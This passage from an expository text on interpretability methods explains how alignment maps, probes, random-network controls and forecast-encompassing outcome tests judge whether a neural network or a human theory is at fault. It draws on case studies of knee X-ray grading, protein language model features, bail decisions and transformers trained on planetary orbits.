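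The network's score for a candidate answer z then depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, where x and y are the two inputs. This expression equals the identity permutation, which changes nothing, exactly when z is the right answer. Wu and colleagues prove that, for certain kinds of matrix, the right answer always gets the highest score.

They compared the explanations using proofs of accuracy instead of swaps. A network's accuracy can always be found by trying every input, which for five cards means 120 × 120 = 14,400 pairs. A good explanation should allow a shortcut. Their program builds an idealised network from the explanation and calculates how far the right answer is ahead of the others in it. It then calculates an upper limit on how much the real network can differ from the idealised one. If a difference that large could not overturn the lead, the program has proved that the real network gets the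 input right.

A false explanation cannot make the guarantee false, because the program checks everything against the network's real weights, but it can make the guarantee weak or slow to compute. With the new explanation, the program guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks and ran three times as fast as trying every input. With the earlier explanations alone, Wu and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee.

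This standard is demanding, and an alignment map cannot meet it by doing the computation in place of the network. But the standard is better at confirming an explanation than at refuting one. For the other 55% of networks, the explanation may be incomplete or the proof may be too crude. Wu and colleagues also had to translate the earlier explanations into programs themselves, and someone else might translate them better. Nobody can try every input to a large language model, and this work contains no comparable proof of how such models add.

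### Tests that a wrong theory can fail

A swapping test can reject a theory only if a false theory would probably have failed it. Restricting the map makes such a failure more likely. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the most flexible map had an almost perfect IIA throughout training, even before the model had learned anything. With rotations, IIA rose roughly as the model learned the task and came close to perfect only at the end. Rotations also failed to find the carry in Llama. Restricted maps can therefore give a negative result, which is the main argument for continuing to use them.

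Sutter and colleagues accept a version of this defence. They advise researchers to use linear maps when there is reason to think the network stores the variable linearly. But they admit they cannot formally justify their intuition that the rotations gave the truer picture of Pythia. Even the rotations sometimes had an IIA above the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too had learned some of the task.

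A restricted map can also reject a true theory. Kantamneni and Tegmark's dials need at least two dimensions each, so a map that looks for a number along a single direction would miss them. If a search using rotations fails to find the carry, that is evidence only against a carry stored in a form that rotations can find. A researcher who suspects another form has to specify it and test for it. The helix is a good example of how to do this because it allows curved storage but specifies the shape of the curve.

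Testing the map on new inputs exposes some false theories. When Sutter and colleagues tested the flexible maps for "Ana and Ben" sentences on names absent from the training data, IIA was low, apparently because the maps had memorised facts about particular names. But parasites pass this test. In a 2026 experiment on Llama, a map learned to make a review's topic (entertainment or food) control whether the model judged the review positive or negative. On words absent from the map's training data, the swap still multiplied the odds of the intended judgement by 37.

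A better way to detect a parasite is to check where ordinary inputs lie. When a variable is genuine, the same value that marks an input also drives the output. In Pythia-1B, sentences with singular subjects already lay in the region where the model writes a singular verb, and sentences with plural subjects lay in the region for plural verbs. For the carry, all the ordinary sums lay in a middle region where the answer did not change, whether or not they needed a carry. Only the swaps pushed them out of that region, at right angles to the direction that separated sums that needed a carry from those that didn't.

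Researchers disagree about whether such links are false. In 2024, Makelov and colleagues described a narrower version of the illusion, in which the map uses a direction that doesn't affect the rest of the network. Other researchers replied that a genuine variable may lie partly along such directions, so a map's use of them doesn't prove the link false. This is a fair objection to relying on geometry alone, but it is weaker for the gender rule or a carry worth 7, which nobody thinks the networks use.

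Such nonsense variables are the most useful control, because they need no theory of how networks store things. They serve the same purpose for alignment maps as control tasks do for probes. The researcher chooses the type of map in advance, fits it to the theory's variable, and then fits the same type of map to variables that the network cannot be using. If the map had worked for a carry worth 10 in Llama and failed for carries worth 1 to 9, that would have been good evidence that Llama uses a carry.

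## How can one tell whether the theory or the network is at fault?

A theory can match a network for spurious reasons, as the carry did in Llama. When the match is poor, the fault may lie in the theory, the network or the mapping between them. Five checks, done in order, can show whether the mapping is at fault and whether the theory describes the network. Determining whether the theory or the network is right about the world requires observations independent of both. This procedure is inferred from work on calibration and interpretability, and no source tests it as a whole.

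### Step 1: fit until accuracy levels off

Training a probe on too few examples can make a theory seem not to fit the network. The researcher should therefore train the probe on growing amounts of data, from several starting points, and plot its accuracy on new inputs. *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar curve from economics, for a lookup table that predicts the sums of money people considered as good as a given lottery ticket. The table's mean squared error on new answers was 69.47 with a tenth of the data, 65.68 with half and 65.58 with all of it, so more data would hardly have helped.

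A flat curve rules out too little training as the cause of the error, but only for the type of map tested. The linear probe for "black" and "white" in Othello also levelled off, at an error above 20%. A more flexible map might do better by computing the variable itself rather than reading it from the network, so the researcher should choose the type of map in advance.

A theory can also misfit because its parameters have the wrong values. *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies* (2024) defines a *logical anomaly* as a smallest set of examples that no permitted version of a theory can fit. No single β in y = βx fits the simple machine's exact outputs at efforts of 2 and 4, so these two examples are a logical anomaly, and a wrong value of β cannot explain the misfit.

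### Step 2: refit on separate families of inputs

Next, the researcher fits the map separately to different kinds of input and checks whether it changes. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, did something similar with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. It had learned to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, explaining more than 99.99% of the variance. They trained it further to predict the force of gravity on each planet, then used a program to search for a formula that summarised its predictions.

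Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. On five samples of solar systems, the search returned five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance. When Vafa and colleagues gave a comparison model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time. The search could therefore find the law, and the changing formulas reflected the network's predictions.

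If the fit stays the same across families of inputs, that rules out a theory that only approximates the network locally, as a straight line approximates a short stretch of a curve. If the fit changes between families, and each family has enough data to determine it, that suggests no single version of the theory covers all the inputs. For probes, comparing predictions is safer than comparing weights, because two probes can point in different directions and still read the same variable. The researcher can compare predictions by training a probe on one family and testing it on another.

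Drift does not show that the theory is wrong about the world. Vafa and colleagues used Newton's laws to generate the orbits, so in their case a true theory failed to describe an accurate network.

### Step 3: try to predict the misfit

A network's outputs contain no noise, so any difference between them and the theory's outputs must depend on the input. To find out whether something simple can predict that difference, the researcher trains a small model on it and tests the model on new inputs.

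It helps to give the small model only the theory's own variables at first. If it can predict the misfit from these, the theory probably has the right variables but the wrong relation between them. In the simple machine, for example, effort alone predicts the misfit that friction causes. If the small model succeeds only with other inputs, the theory probably lacks a variable. If it never succeeds, the misfit may be a collection of unrelated exceptions, such as memorised examples, which no single new variable would explain. The small model may also be too weak, so a failure is less informative than a success.

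### Step 4: try a rival vocabulary at equal capacity

A theory may fit a network moderately well when another fits it almost perfectly. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on simulated orbits and used linear probes to look for the variables in Newton's and Kepler's accounts. Newton's account predicts a planet's next position from the force on it. Kepler's describes the whole orbit as an ellipse, so its variables include the lengths of the axes. The scores below are R², the share of a variable's variance that the best probe explains.

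| Positions the network can see | Newton's forces | Kepler's ellipses |
|---|---|---|
| The last 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |
| The last 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |

Someone who tested only Newton's variables on the first network might have reported a good but imperfect fit. The comparison suggests that this network fits an ellipse to the past positions and continues the curve. Newton's theory and the ellipse both describe these orbits correctly, so neither the theory nor the network has to be wrong.

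Liu and colleagues also traced part of the earlier failure to the way Vafa and colleagues encoded positions. The earlier network received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate symbols and had to learn which symbols stood for nearby places. The best linear prediction of position from the network's representations of those symbols had an R² of only 0.86. Without accurate distances, the network could hardly compute a force. Better encoding led networks to Newton's variables only when their input was also limited to a few past positions.

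This step can only rank vocabularies that someone has thought of. As with the rival grammars, the labels should be about equally hard to learn. Showing that the networks use the variables that fit best would require interventions.

### Step 5: test networks whose workings are known

The researcher can check the method by applying it to a network built to use the theory. For school addition, this could be a network that has to output each carry before the sum. If the researcher can't use the map to find the carry there, failing to find it in another network is only weak evidence that it's absent. Networks with random weights provide the opposite check, as they did for the sentiment probes on BERT, because the method shouldn't find the theory in an untrained network.

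Vafa and colleagues used untrained networks in this way for Othello. They gave each board position an arbitrary label, 0 or 1, trained networks on a small sample, and checked whether two lists of moves that led to the same board got the same answer. A transformer that had already learned Othello gave the same answer for 70.3% of such pairs. An untrained one did so for 70.8%, and it was better at giving different answers for different boards. So learning the game hadn't made this transformer base its answers on the board in a new task. Vafa and colleagues suspect such networks group positions by their legal moves, since networks trained to reconstruct the board often got the board wrong but the legal moves right.

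*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that such controls can take little compute. Twenty randomised networks are enough for a significance test at the 5% level, because the p-value is 1/21 if the real network outscores them all. Researchers can also scramble only one block of the network, or use a version saved partway through training, to find out where a result comes from.

If a researcher can use the map to find the theory's variables in the purpose-built network but not in the real one, and a rival vocabulary fits the real one better, there are good grounds for saying that the theory misdescribes the real network, though that network may still be wrong about the world.

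### The outcome test

An *outcome test* checks whether a network's departures from the theory predict what happens. For each case, let t be the theory's prediction, n the network's output and y the observed outcome. Then compute

c = Σ(n − t)(y − t) / Σ(n − t)²

Here n − t is the network's departure from the theory, and y − t is the correction the theory needed. If the departures equal the corrections, c is 1.

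The value one half is a dividing line. The network's error is y − n = (y − t) − (n − t). Squaring this and adding up the cases gives

Σ(y − n)² = Σ(y − t)² − 2Σ(n − t)(y − t) + Σ(n − t)²

The middle sum is c·Σ(n − t)², so

Σ(y − n)² − Σ(y − t)² = (1 − 2c)·Σ(n − t)²

The right side is negative exactly when c is greater than one half. The network's mean squared error is then below the theory's.

For the simple machine, the theory t = 0.65x predicts 1.30, 2.60 and 3.90 at efforts of 2, 4 and 6, but the machine delivers 1.18, 2.17 and 3.00. The corrections needed are −0.12, −0.43 and −0.90, and their squares add up to 1.009, so the theory's mean squared error is 0.336. The table compares three possible networks.

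| Network's departures from the theory | Network's outputs | c | Network's mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1.18, 2.17, 3.00 | 1 | 0 |
| Twice too large | 1.06, 1.74, 2.10 | 0.5 | 0.336 |
| Right size, wrong sign | 1.42, 3.03, 4.80 | −1 | 1.346 |

For the network whose departures are twice too large, the top of the fraction doubles and the bottom quadruples, so c is 0.5. This network is exactly as inaccurate as the theory, but the average of its output and the theory's prediction is right at every effort. In general, c is the weight on the network that makes the combination (1 − c)t + cn most accurate. If c is between 0 and 0.5, the network is less accurate than the theory, but adding a fraction of its departures to the theory's predictions would improve them.

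The engineer should find the theory's best-fitting parameters before the test. Suppose refitting β to the three outcomes lowers it from 0.65 to 0.519. For the network whose departures were twice as large as they should have been, c then falls from 0.5 to 0.07, because much of its apparent merit had come from correcting a slope that was too steep for these efforts. The network that was right still has a c of 1. In practice, the engineer should fit β to one set of outcomes and compute c on another.

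Noise in the outcomes makes c uncertain. If the noise is independent, with standard deviation σ, the standard deviation of c is σ/√Σ(n − t)². With σ = 0.1, that is 0.10 for the network that is right. If that network's departures from the theory were a tenth as large, the standard deviation would be 1.0, and three outcomes would be almost useless. Outcomes are therefore most useful where the theory and the network disagree most. But large disagreements also dominate the result. Here, the single case at x = 6 provides 80% of the denominator. Computing c separately for each family of inputs guards against one extreme case determining the overall conclusion.

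### Forecast encompassing

Economists have long used this regression to compare forecasts. Clements and Harvey (2006), in *Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts*, write one version as

e₁ = α + β(e₁ − e₂) + ε

where e₁ and e₂ are the errors of two forecasts. If the theory makes the first forecast and the network the second, then e₁ = y − t and e₁ − e₂ = n − t, so β is the same as c apart from the constant α. One forecast *encompasses* another, in the definition of Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1998), in *Tests for Forecast Encompassing*, if the best combination gives it all the weight. The theory encompasses the network when c is 0, and the network encompasses the theory when c is 1.

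According to Clements and Harvey, Chong and Hendry introduced encompassing tests in 1986 to check whether large economic models were correctly specified when the usual tests might be impractical. Their use here is similar, although applying them to a theory and a network is an inference.

Comparing average errors is simpler, but it shows only which forecast is better. *Forecast encompassing tests as a means of forecast comparison*, from The Economics Network, gives a teaching example with artificial data in which two forecasts have mean squared errors of 8.81 and 0.17. A regression with both weights unrestricted gives the worse forecast a weight of 0.012, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so that forecast adds nothing. But a forecast with no advantage in accuracy can add a great deal, as with the network whose departures were twice as large as they should have been.

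If a theory is wrong by the same amount everywhere, a network that corrects only this offset gets a c of 1 when the regression omits α. Including α accounts for the offset, so the network gets credit only for departures from the theory that vary in the right way. Clements and Harvey also show that the regression above can detect value in a second forecast when the regression with free weights does not, if the forecasts use their information inefficiently. It is therefore sensible to run both regressions.

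The usual significance tests also need care. Harvey and colleagues found that the ordinary least-squares test is unreliable when the errors are not normally distributed. *Direct Multi-Step Forecast based Comparison of Nested Models via an Encompassing Test* (2023) deals with cases where one model contains the other. If the larger model's extra variables are useless, both models make nearly the same forecasts, and the standard statistics are no longer valid. The same problem could arise when comparing a concept bottleneck with a version that adds a residual channel.

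### Using a network to criticise a theory

*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) uses a network's disagreements with a theory to find what the theory lacks. The data came from the Moral Machine, an online survey in which people choose which of two groups a driverless car will kill. The study used about 15 million choices in which both groups were pedestrians. The theory gave each type of character a value and subtracted penalties for crossing illegally and for making the car swerve. It had 22 parameters, and the network had more than 3,000. On new choices, the theory predicted people's answers correctly 75.6% of the time and the network 76.8%.

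The obvious way to improve the theory would be to look at its largest errors, y − t. But outcomes contain noise. If f is the true average response and σ² is the variance of the noise, then

E(y − t)² = E(f − t)² + σ²

When there are many cases, noise will cause most of the theory's largest errors. *Scientific regret minimisation* therefore uses the largest values of n − t, the gap between the network's and the theory's predictions, because a network trained on enough data smooths out much of the noise. This works when the network's own errors add less than σ² to the comparison. Checking that directly would require knowing f, which nobody can observe, so Agrawal and colleagues took the point at which the network outperformed the theory as a rough sign that they had enough data.

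For example, the theory's largest error was probably due to noise in the data. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 participants apparently chose to kill four people and spare a dog and three cats, while the theory had predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. In 44 similar dilemmas, between 11.3% and 25.5% of participants made that choice, which suggests the theory was about right.

The theory and the network disagreed most when a person was crossing illegally and an animal legally, and these disagreements revealed a gap in the theory. In one such dilemma, the theory predicted that 69.9% of participants would kill the person, the network predicted 27.2%, and 30.1% did. The theory summed the penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally, and the total outweighed the difference in value between a person and an animal. Agrawal and colleagues added a rule that favours humans over animals, along with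 several others. After four rounds, the theory was right 76.8% of the time, as often as the network.

The published figures also allow an outcome test. For the five dilemmas with the largest n − t, c is 0.94, though this makes the network look better than it is because it had trained on most of the data. For the five with the largest y − t, c is 1.31. Choosing cases by the theory's errors (y − t) selects extreme outcomes, which inflates c. A researcher should therefore choose cases by how much the theory and the network disagree (n − t), before seeing the outcomes.

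Agrawal and colleagues then tested three of their discoveries in new experiments, registering their predictions in advance. One discovery was that people protect criminals less than other humans when the alternative is to kill a dog, and all 18 comparisons supported it. Another concerned children who cross illegally. Three of the four predicted effects appeared, and in seven of the eight cases where no effect was predicted, none appeared. All eight predictions in the third experiment held. These experiments are better evidence than the theory's improved fit, because a theory revised until it agrees with a network can copy the network's mistakes.

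### How much a theory leaves unexplained

A theory can be inaccurate because it is wrong or because nobody could predict the outcome from the available information. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, separate the two with a measure they call *completeness*:

completeness = (naive error − theory's error) / (naive error − best possible error)

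The naive error is the error of a simple rule such as guessing. A lookup table that predicts the average or most common response to each question gives an estimate of the best possible error, but this requires many responses per question. The table of results uses figures from the 2019 version of the paper.

| What the theory predicts | Naive error | Theory's error | Lookup table's error | Completeness |
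|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a lottery, expected utility | 103.81 | 99.67 | 65.58 | 11% |
| Value of a lottery, prospect theory | 103.81 | 67.38 | 65.58 | 95% |
| First move in a game | 0.66 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 68% |
| First move, games with one clearly attractive move | 0.66 | 0.28 | 0.27 | 97% |
| People's imitations of coin flips | 0.25 | 0.2492 | 0.2441 | 14% |

Expected utility theory assumes that people weigh outcomes by their probabilities, while prospect theory allows for people distorting the probabilities and treating losses differently from gains. Almost all of prospect theory's seemingly large error comes from people giving different answers to the same question. Reducing this error would take new information, such as facts about each person.

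The theory of coin flips, by contrast, makes poor use of the information it already has. It predicts the eighth flip from the previous seven, but captures only 14% of what can be predicted from those seven. A table that uses only the number of heads among them captures 59%. Completeness can therefore help distinguish a missing variable from a wrong relation, as predicting the misfit is also meant to do.

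In most problems, no input occurs often enough to build a lookup table, but one can use a good network instead. If the network doesn't reach the lowest possible error, the theory will look more complete than it is. Completeness also depends on the cases chosen, as the two rows for games show.

High completeness is weak evidence for a theory that could have fitted almost anything. Fudenberg and Liang (2020) therefore pair it with *restrictiveness*, which measures how badly a theory fits arbitrary patterns of behaviour. This is much like testing a map on random networks. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) reports an apparent trade-off between the two measures. A newer version of completeness, from *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026), is based on all the predictions a theory allows, not only the best-fitting one, so a theory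 scores lower if many of its permitted settings fit badly.

### When outcomes mislead

The outcome test is circular if the outcomes came from the theory. If specialists use their own rule to label the test cases, then y = t, every needed correction is zero, and c is 0 even for a perfect network. Taking only some of the outcomes from the theory also distorts c. If the engineer measures the machine at efforts of 2 and 4 but fills in the result at 6 from the formula 0.65x, c falls from 1 to 0.20 for the network that is right. The test can also mislead when doctors act on a correct warning and prevent the illness, because the warning then looks like a mistake.

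A high c can also come from a shortcut, like the laterality markers on the COVID-19 X-rays. A network's departures from a theory of lung disease could then predict the diagnosis even though the theory isn't missing a fact about lungs. Agrawal and colleagues mention a similar finding by Zech and colleagues, that networks had relied on hospital-specific information in medical images. Agrawal and colleagues argue that having a person choose the new variables helps keep such information out of a theory, but that works only if the person recognises the shortcut. Repeating the test at new hospitals is a stronger safeguard, because c should fall wherever the shortcut no longer works.

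In Clements and Harvey's simulations, a second forecast can improve on the first by using a variable that stands in for one the first omitted. It can do so even when its variable is unrelated to the omitted one, if the first forecast's variable is correlated with both. The first forecast's variable then has the wrong weight, and the second forecast helps to correct it. So a high c shows that the theory's predictions can be improved, but the information that improves them may not be the missing variable.

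### What a failed test condemns

No experiment tests a theory alone. To predict the result of a probe or a swap, a researcher must assume that the theory describes the network, that the map can find the theory's variables, and that the labels measure them. If the prediction fails, the researcher can conclude only that at least one of these assumptions is false. Philosophers call this the *Duhem–Quine problem*, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. The outcome test has the same problem, because a faulty measurement of y can make a sound theory look wrong.

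Probability can help a researcher judge whether a failed test is due to the theory or the map, which logic alone doesn't settle. Suppose the researcher thinks there is an 80% chance that the theory describes the network and, independently, a 50% chance that the map is good enough to show it. Assume the labels are sound, and the test succeeds if the theory and the map are both right and fails otherwise. After a failure, the theory still has a 67% chance of being right, because the map is more likely to be wrong. If the map had first worked on several purpose-built networks, the researcher might put its chance of being good enough at 95%. The same failure would then leave the theory with a 17% chance of being right. The controls in step 5 therefore largely determine how much a failure counts against the theory.

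Probes and swaps won't reveal that a theory is false if the network has learned it faithfully, as with the specialists' rule about the harmless shadow. The value of c doesn't help either, because n and t never differ, which makes c zero divided by zero. Someone has to check the predictions shared by the theory and the network against independent outcomes.

The table gives the most likely verdict for each combination of results. Except in the first row, it assumes that the map passed its controls. It also assumes that the outcomes are independent of the theory and that the researcher has looked for shortcuts.

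| Fit between theory and network | Comparison with outcomes | Most likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Poor, and the map also fails on a network built to use the theory | Not yet useful | The map is at fault, and the theory remains untested |
| Poor | c near 1 | The network is right where they differ, and the theory lacks a variable or relates its variables wrongly |
| Poor | c clearly between 0 and 1 | Both are partly wrong: the network's departures help but are too large or mixed with errors |
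| Poor | c near 0 or negative | The network is at fault where they differ, and the theory may still have errors of its own |
| Poor inside the network, but the final predictions agree | c undefined, errors small | The theory predicts the world well, but the network reaches its answers in another way |
| Good | c undefined, errors small | The theory describes the network and has survived this test against the world |
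| Good | c undefined, errors large and systematic | The theory is false, and the network has learned it faithfully |

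## What did comparisons with real outcomes show?

Researchers have compared a human theory, a network and a real outcome in medicine, biology, law and astronomy. None of these comparisons followed all the steps in the previous section, but each gives some evidence about whether the theory or the network was at fault. Networks revealed gaps in human accounts of knee pain, proteins and judges' decisions. For planetary orbits, the theory was right, and a very accurate network had not learned it.

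### Knee X-rays

Radiologists usually grade osteoarthritis of the knee on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which runs from 0 to 4. They look for bone spurs, hardened bone, deformity and a narrowed space between the bones. The human theory here is that these signs capture how bad a knee is. The scale dates from 1957, and its makers worked with white British patients.

Koh and colleagues built their knee bottleneck model on this theory. It predicts ten clinical signs, then uses them to predict the grade. On a shortened scale from 0 to 3, its root mean square error was 0.418, slightly lower than an ordinary network's 0.441. A bottleneck model trained on about a quarter of the data did as well as the ordinary network trained on all of it.

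The vocabulary did very well on this test, but it could hardly have failed, because radiologists had judged the ten signs and they use those same signs to decide the grade. As with the shadow that the specialists considered harmless, a test against those grades can't reveal anything the radiologists overlook when grading.

In 2021 a team of computer scientists and economists took X-rays from the same source, the Osteoarthritis Initiative, and trained a network on the patients' own reports of pain. They wanted to know why Black patients in the United States report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade. The cause might lie outside the knee, in stress for example, or it might be damage inside the knee that the grade misses. They trained the network on 2,877 patients, tested it on another 1,295, and minimised

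(pain − predicted pain)² + λ Σ(sign − predicted sign)²

This resembles joint training of a bottleneck, because the network also learns to predict the grade and 18 other signs. But the network does not have to predict pain from these signs, so it can use anything visible in the X-ray.

To measure the racial gap, the team fitted

pain score = a + b·G + c·S

where G is 1 for Black patients and 0 for everyone else, and S is a measure of severity. The gap that severity leaves unexplained is b. Without S it was 10.6 points on a 100-point scale. With the radiologists' grade as S it fell to 9.7, and with the network's prediction it fell to 6.1. The grade therefore accounted for 9% of the gap (with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 16%) and the network for 43% (33% to 56%). To be fair to the grade, the team had first converted each of its five levels into the pain score that best matched it.

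When the team predicted pain from both measures at once, the network's prediction still helped, but the grade no longer made a statistically detectable difference (p = 0.20). This is close to what forecasters call encompassing. Among patients with equal pain at the start, those whose network prediction was one standard deviation worse had 1.5 times the odds of severe pain at a later visit.

As a check on their methods, the same team also trained a network of the same design to predict the grade, and it explained 87% of the variance. That result alone would have shown a good fit between network and theory and given no reason to doubt the grade.

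A network can also predict pain by a shortcut, so the team tested several less interesting explanations. The network explained 16% of the variance in pain (R² = 0.16), compared with 10% for the grade. In a regression predicting pain with no controls, the coefficient on the network's prediction was 0.94.

| Rival explanation | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The network only grades more finely | Sort its predictions into five groups of the same sizes as the grades | R² of 0.15 |
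| It reweights signs that radiologists know | Control for the grade and 18 other signs | Coefficient of 0.95 |
| It detects race or social class | Control for race, income and education | Coefficient of 0.83 |
| It recognises the clinic | Test at a site left out of training | Average R² of 0.13 |

The second check is weaker than it looks because, apart from joint-space narrowing, the Initiative's radiologists scored the 18 signs only in patients who developed osteoarthritis in at least one knee at some point. The team assumed that all other patients had none of these other signs. The network may therefore be relying partly on familiar signs in knees that nobody scored, in which case the gap would be in the records rather than the vocabulary.

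The network also leaves unexplained more than half of the racial gap and most of the variation in pain between patients. The team couldn't say what in the knee the network responds to. Networks trained without any Black patients explained 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grade did, while networks trained on equally large but diverse groups explained 4.9 times as much on average. This fits the suspicion that a scale developed with one population misses causes of pain in another, though it doesn't identify those causes.

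I would not conclude that the grade is false as a record of visible damage.

The grade seems to miss some of what makes a knee hurt, which matters because patients with higher grades are more likely to get surgery. If surgeons used the network's prediction instead of the grade to choose among patients in severe pain, the share of Black patients' knees that qualified for surgery would rise from 11% to 22%. The team called this part of their analysis speculative because they had not observed how surgeons decide.

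Developers are still training networks to reproduce the grade. *ClinNet* (2026) calls it the widely adopted gold standard, but notes that radiologists often disagree about early disease, both with one another and with their own earlier readings. *Knee-xRAI* (2026) reports that when its developers removed the evidence of joint-space narrowing, the share of grade 4 knees their system recognised fell from 88% to zero. The developers present this match with clinical practice as a reason for doctors to trust the system. The match is good evidence that the system follows the grading rules, but it can't show whether those rules capture the causes of pain.

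### Labels missing from a protein database

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns from such chains much as an ordinary language model learns from text. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained sparse autoencoders on a small version of one such network, ESM-2. They compared the network's features with 433 concepts from Swiss-Prot, a reviewed database that records which parts of a protein form, for example, a binding site or a recognisable motif.

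In the best layer, 2,548 features matched a concept well, compared with at most 46 neurons in any layer. These matches depend on what the network learned, since none remained after Simon and Zou shuffled its weights. Hundreds of features in the shuffled network still responded to particular amino acids.

How well a feature matches also depends on how finely the database divides a protein. One feature responds to just two positions in a region called the tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of amino acids long. It was never wrong on the test proteins, so its precision was 1, but it picked out only 1.1% of the labelled amino acids. The usual combined score is

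F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

which gives 0.02. Simon and Zou instead counted a domain as found if the feature responded anywhere inside it. Recall then rose to 1, and so did F1. Under the usual scoring, a perfect detector of the domain would have looked almost useless.

Some apparent mistakes turned out to be gaps in the Swiss-Prot database. One feature responds to a single amino acid in a motif called the Nudix box. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. Simon and Zou found a Nudix motif listed for the remaining protein in another database, InterPro. They found a similar case for a domain called peptidase S1. A third feature suggested binding sites in a family of bacterial enzymes, but they had no independent record of those sites and said the suggestions needed further validation.

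In the two confirmed cases, the labels were at fault. Biologists already had the concept of a Nudix box but had not recorded this example of it. The InterPro check was weaker than an experiment and confirmed only that the motif occurs somewhere in the protein. We can't tell from a few chosen examples how often a disagreement means a missing label and how often the feature is wrong.

*Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features* (Silberg, Simon and Zou, 2025) took the approach further with an automated procedure that found at least 491 labels missing from CATH, a database that classifies proteins by their structure. The procedure also compared the shapes of the regions where each feature was active. Of 10,240 features, 615 were active in regions of consistently similar shape in proteins that nobody had annotated. Shape is better evidence than another list of labels,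 provided that the structures don't come from a closely related network.

Such databases are probably incomplete. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that by 2025 curators had entered only about 350 motifs in a standard collection, because identifying one takes a lot of laboratory work. A feature without a label may therefore reflect a real pattern that nobody has recorded. *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology* (Adams et al., 2025) treats predictive unlabeled features as hypotheses about unknown mechanisms.

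*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* connects such features to a physical property, the melting temperature at which small antibodies lose their shape. Features associated with high melting temperatures responded to known stabilising parts of the molecule, and also to amino acids that nobody had linked to stability. Those amino acids remain candidates for stabilising the molecule. Changing one and measuring the melting temperature again would test whether it does.

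### Judges and faces

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant should wait for trial at home or in jail. *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2024) examined what influences that decision. The reference theory combined the defendant's demographic details with the facial traits that psychologists already thought important, such as looking trustworthy or dominant. The network learned to predict the judge's decision from the defendant's mug shot alone.

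The mug shot alone accounted for up to half of the variation predictable from the available information. Demographics and the known facial traits did not explain the network's success. Ludwig and Mullainathan identified two further features with help from human participants. Judges were less likely to jail defendants who looked well groomed or had fuller faces.

The theory is about what judges do, so their decisions are the right outcome to compare it with. The same decisions would be a poor test of a theory about which defendants are dangerous, because judges make mistakes. This network was trained to reproduce the judges' decisions, including the mistakes.

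The features improve predictions of judges' decisions, but it is less certain that they influence the judges. A well-groomed defendant may also be calmer or better dressed in court, and a judge might respond to that instead. The photographs and decisions alone can't show which it is, but an experiment that changed only the grooming could.

### Orbits and the inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues invented the *inductive bias probe* to test whether their transformer, which predicted simulated orbits almost perfectly, had also learned Newton's explanation of planetary motion.

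A network's *inductive bias* is its tendency to fill in missing information in one way rather than another. Many rules can fit a few examples of a new task, and the network's answers to new questions show which kind it tends to use. The probe tests whether those answers depend on the *state*, which is the set of values of the variables in a given theory. In Othello the state is the board, and for an orbit it is the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.

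The researcher invents a task whose answers depend only on the state, trains the network further on a small sample, and collects its answers on new inputs. Then the researcher starts again from the original network with another invented task. When the answers are yes or no, two scores summarise the results:

R-IB = P(same answer | same state)

D-IB = 1 − P(same answer | different states)

Both scores are necessary. A network that answered "yes" to everything would have a perfect R-IB, because it would always treat equal states alike, but its D-IB would be zero.

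Orbits vary continuously, so Vafa and colleagues measured how close the answers were. If m(x) is the retrained network's answer for orbit x, the closeness of two orbits is

−E[(m(x) − m(x′))²]

where E is the average over the invented tasks. Suppose one task is to report twice a planet's distance plus its speed. Two planets with a speed of 3 and distances of 1.00 and 1.01 should get answers of 5.00 and 5.02. They should also get similar answers in most other tasks of this kind, so a network that relied on the state would treat them as close. Vafa and colleagues used 100 tasks with 100 examples each, and compared the transformer with a model that received the true states. The transformer often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states, and different answers for orbits in similar ones.

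The probe tests only whether two states are the same, so its result doesn't depend on which of two equivalent vocabularies describes them. This is an advantage over ordinary probes, which gave opposite results for "black" and "mine" in Othello. A network can also score well on it, as an LSTM (an older type of network) did in a simple task about moving along a line of five positions. The LSTM had an R-IB of 0.78 and a D-IB of 0.92, while a transformer had 0.48 and 0.68.

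A network with a low score may still have learned something useful about the state. In Vafa and colleagues' own Othello results, a transformer trained on Othello scored no better on the probe than an untrained one. Yet when both were then trained to report whether black or white had more discs, the first was right 95.6% of the time and the second 75.4%. Knowing part of the board is often enough to tell who has more discs, but it helps little with the probe, which gives each board an arbitrary label. The probe therefore seems to set a stricter standard than many real tasks do.

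### The force law

The more famous result is that the transformer's predictions of force implied nonsensical laws of gravity. Vafa and colleagues had made the task fairly easy by giving the network two true forces from every test system. Masses don't change within a system, so the network only had to infer the effect of distance. When they trained another transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, the search for a formula returned m₁/eʳ, which at least decreases with distance but leaves out the second mass.

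The formulas have received more attention than they deserve. The search combined a few operations, such as sines and exponentials, into the short expression that best summarised the network's predictions. It returns a formula even when the predictions are poor, and that formula may look bizarre. So the formulas are good evidence that the network predicted forces badly, but they don't show that it contains five strange laws.

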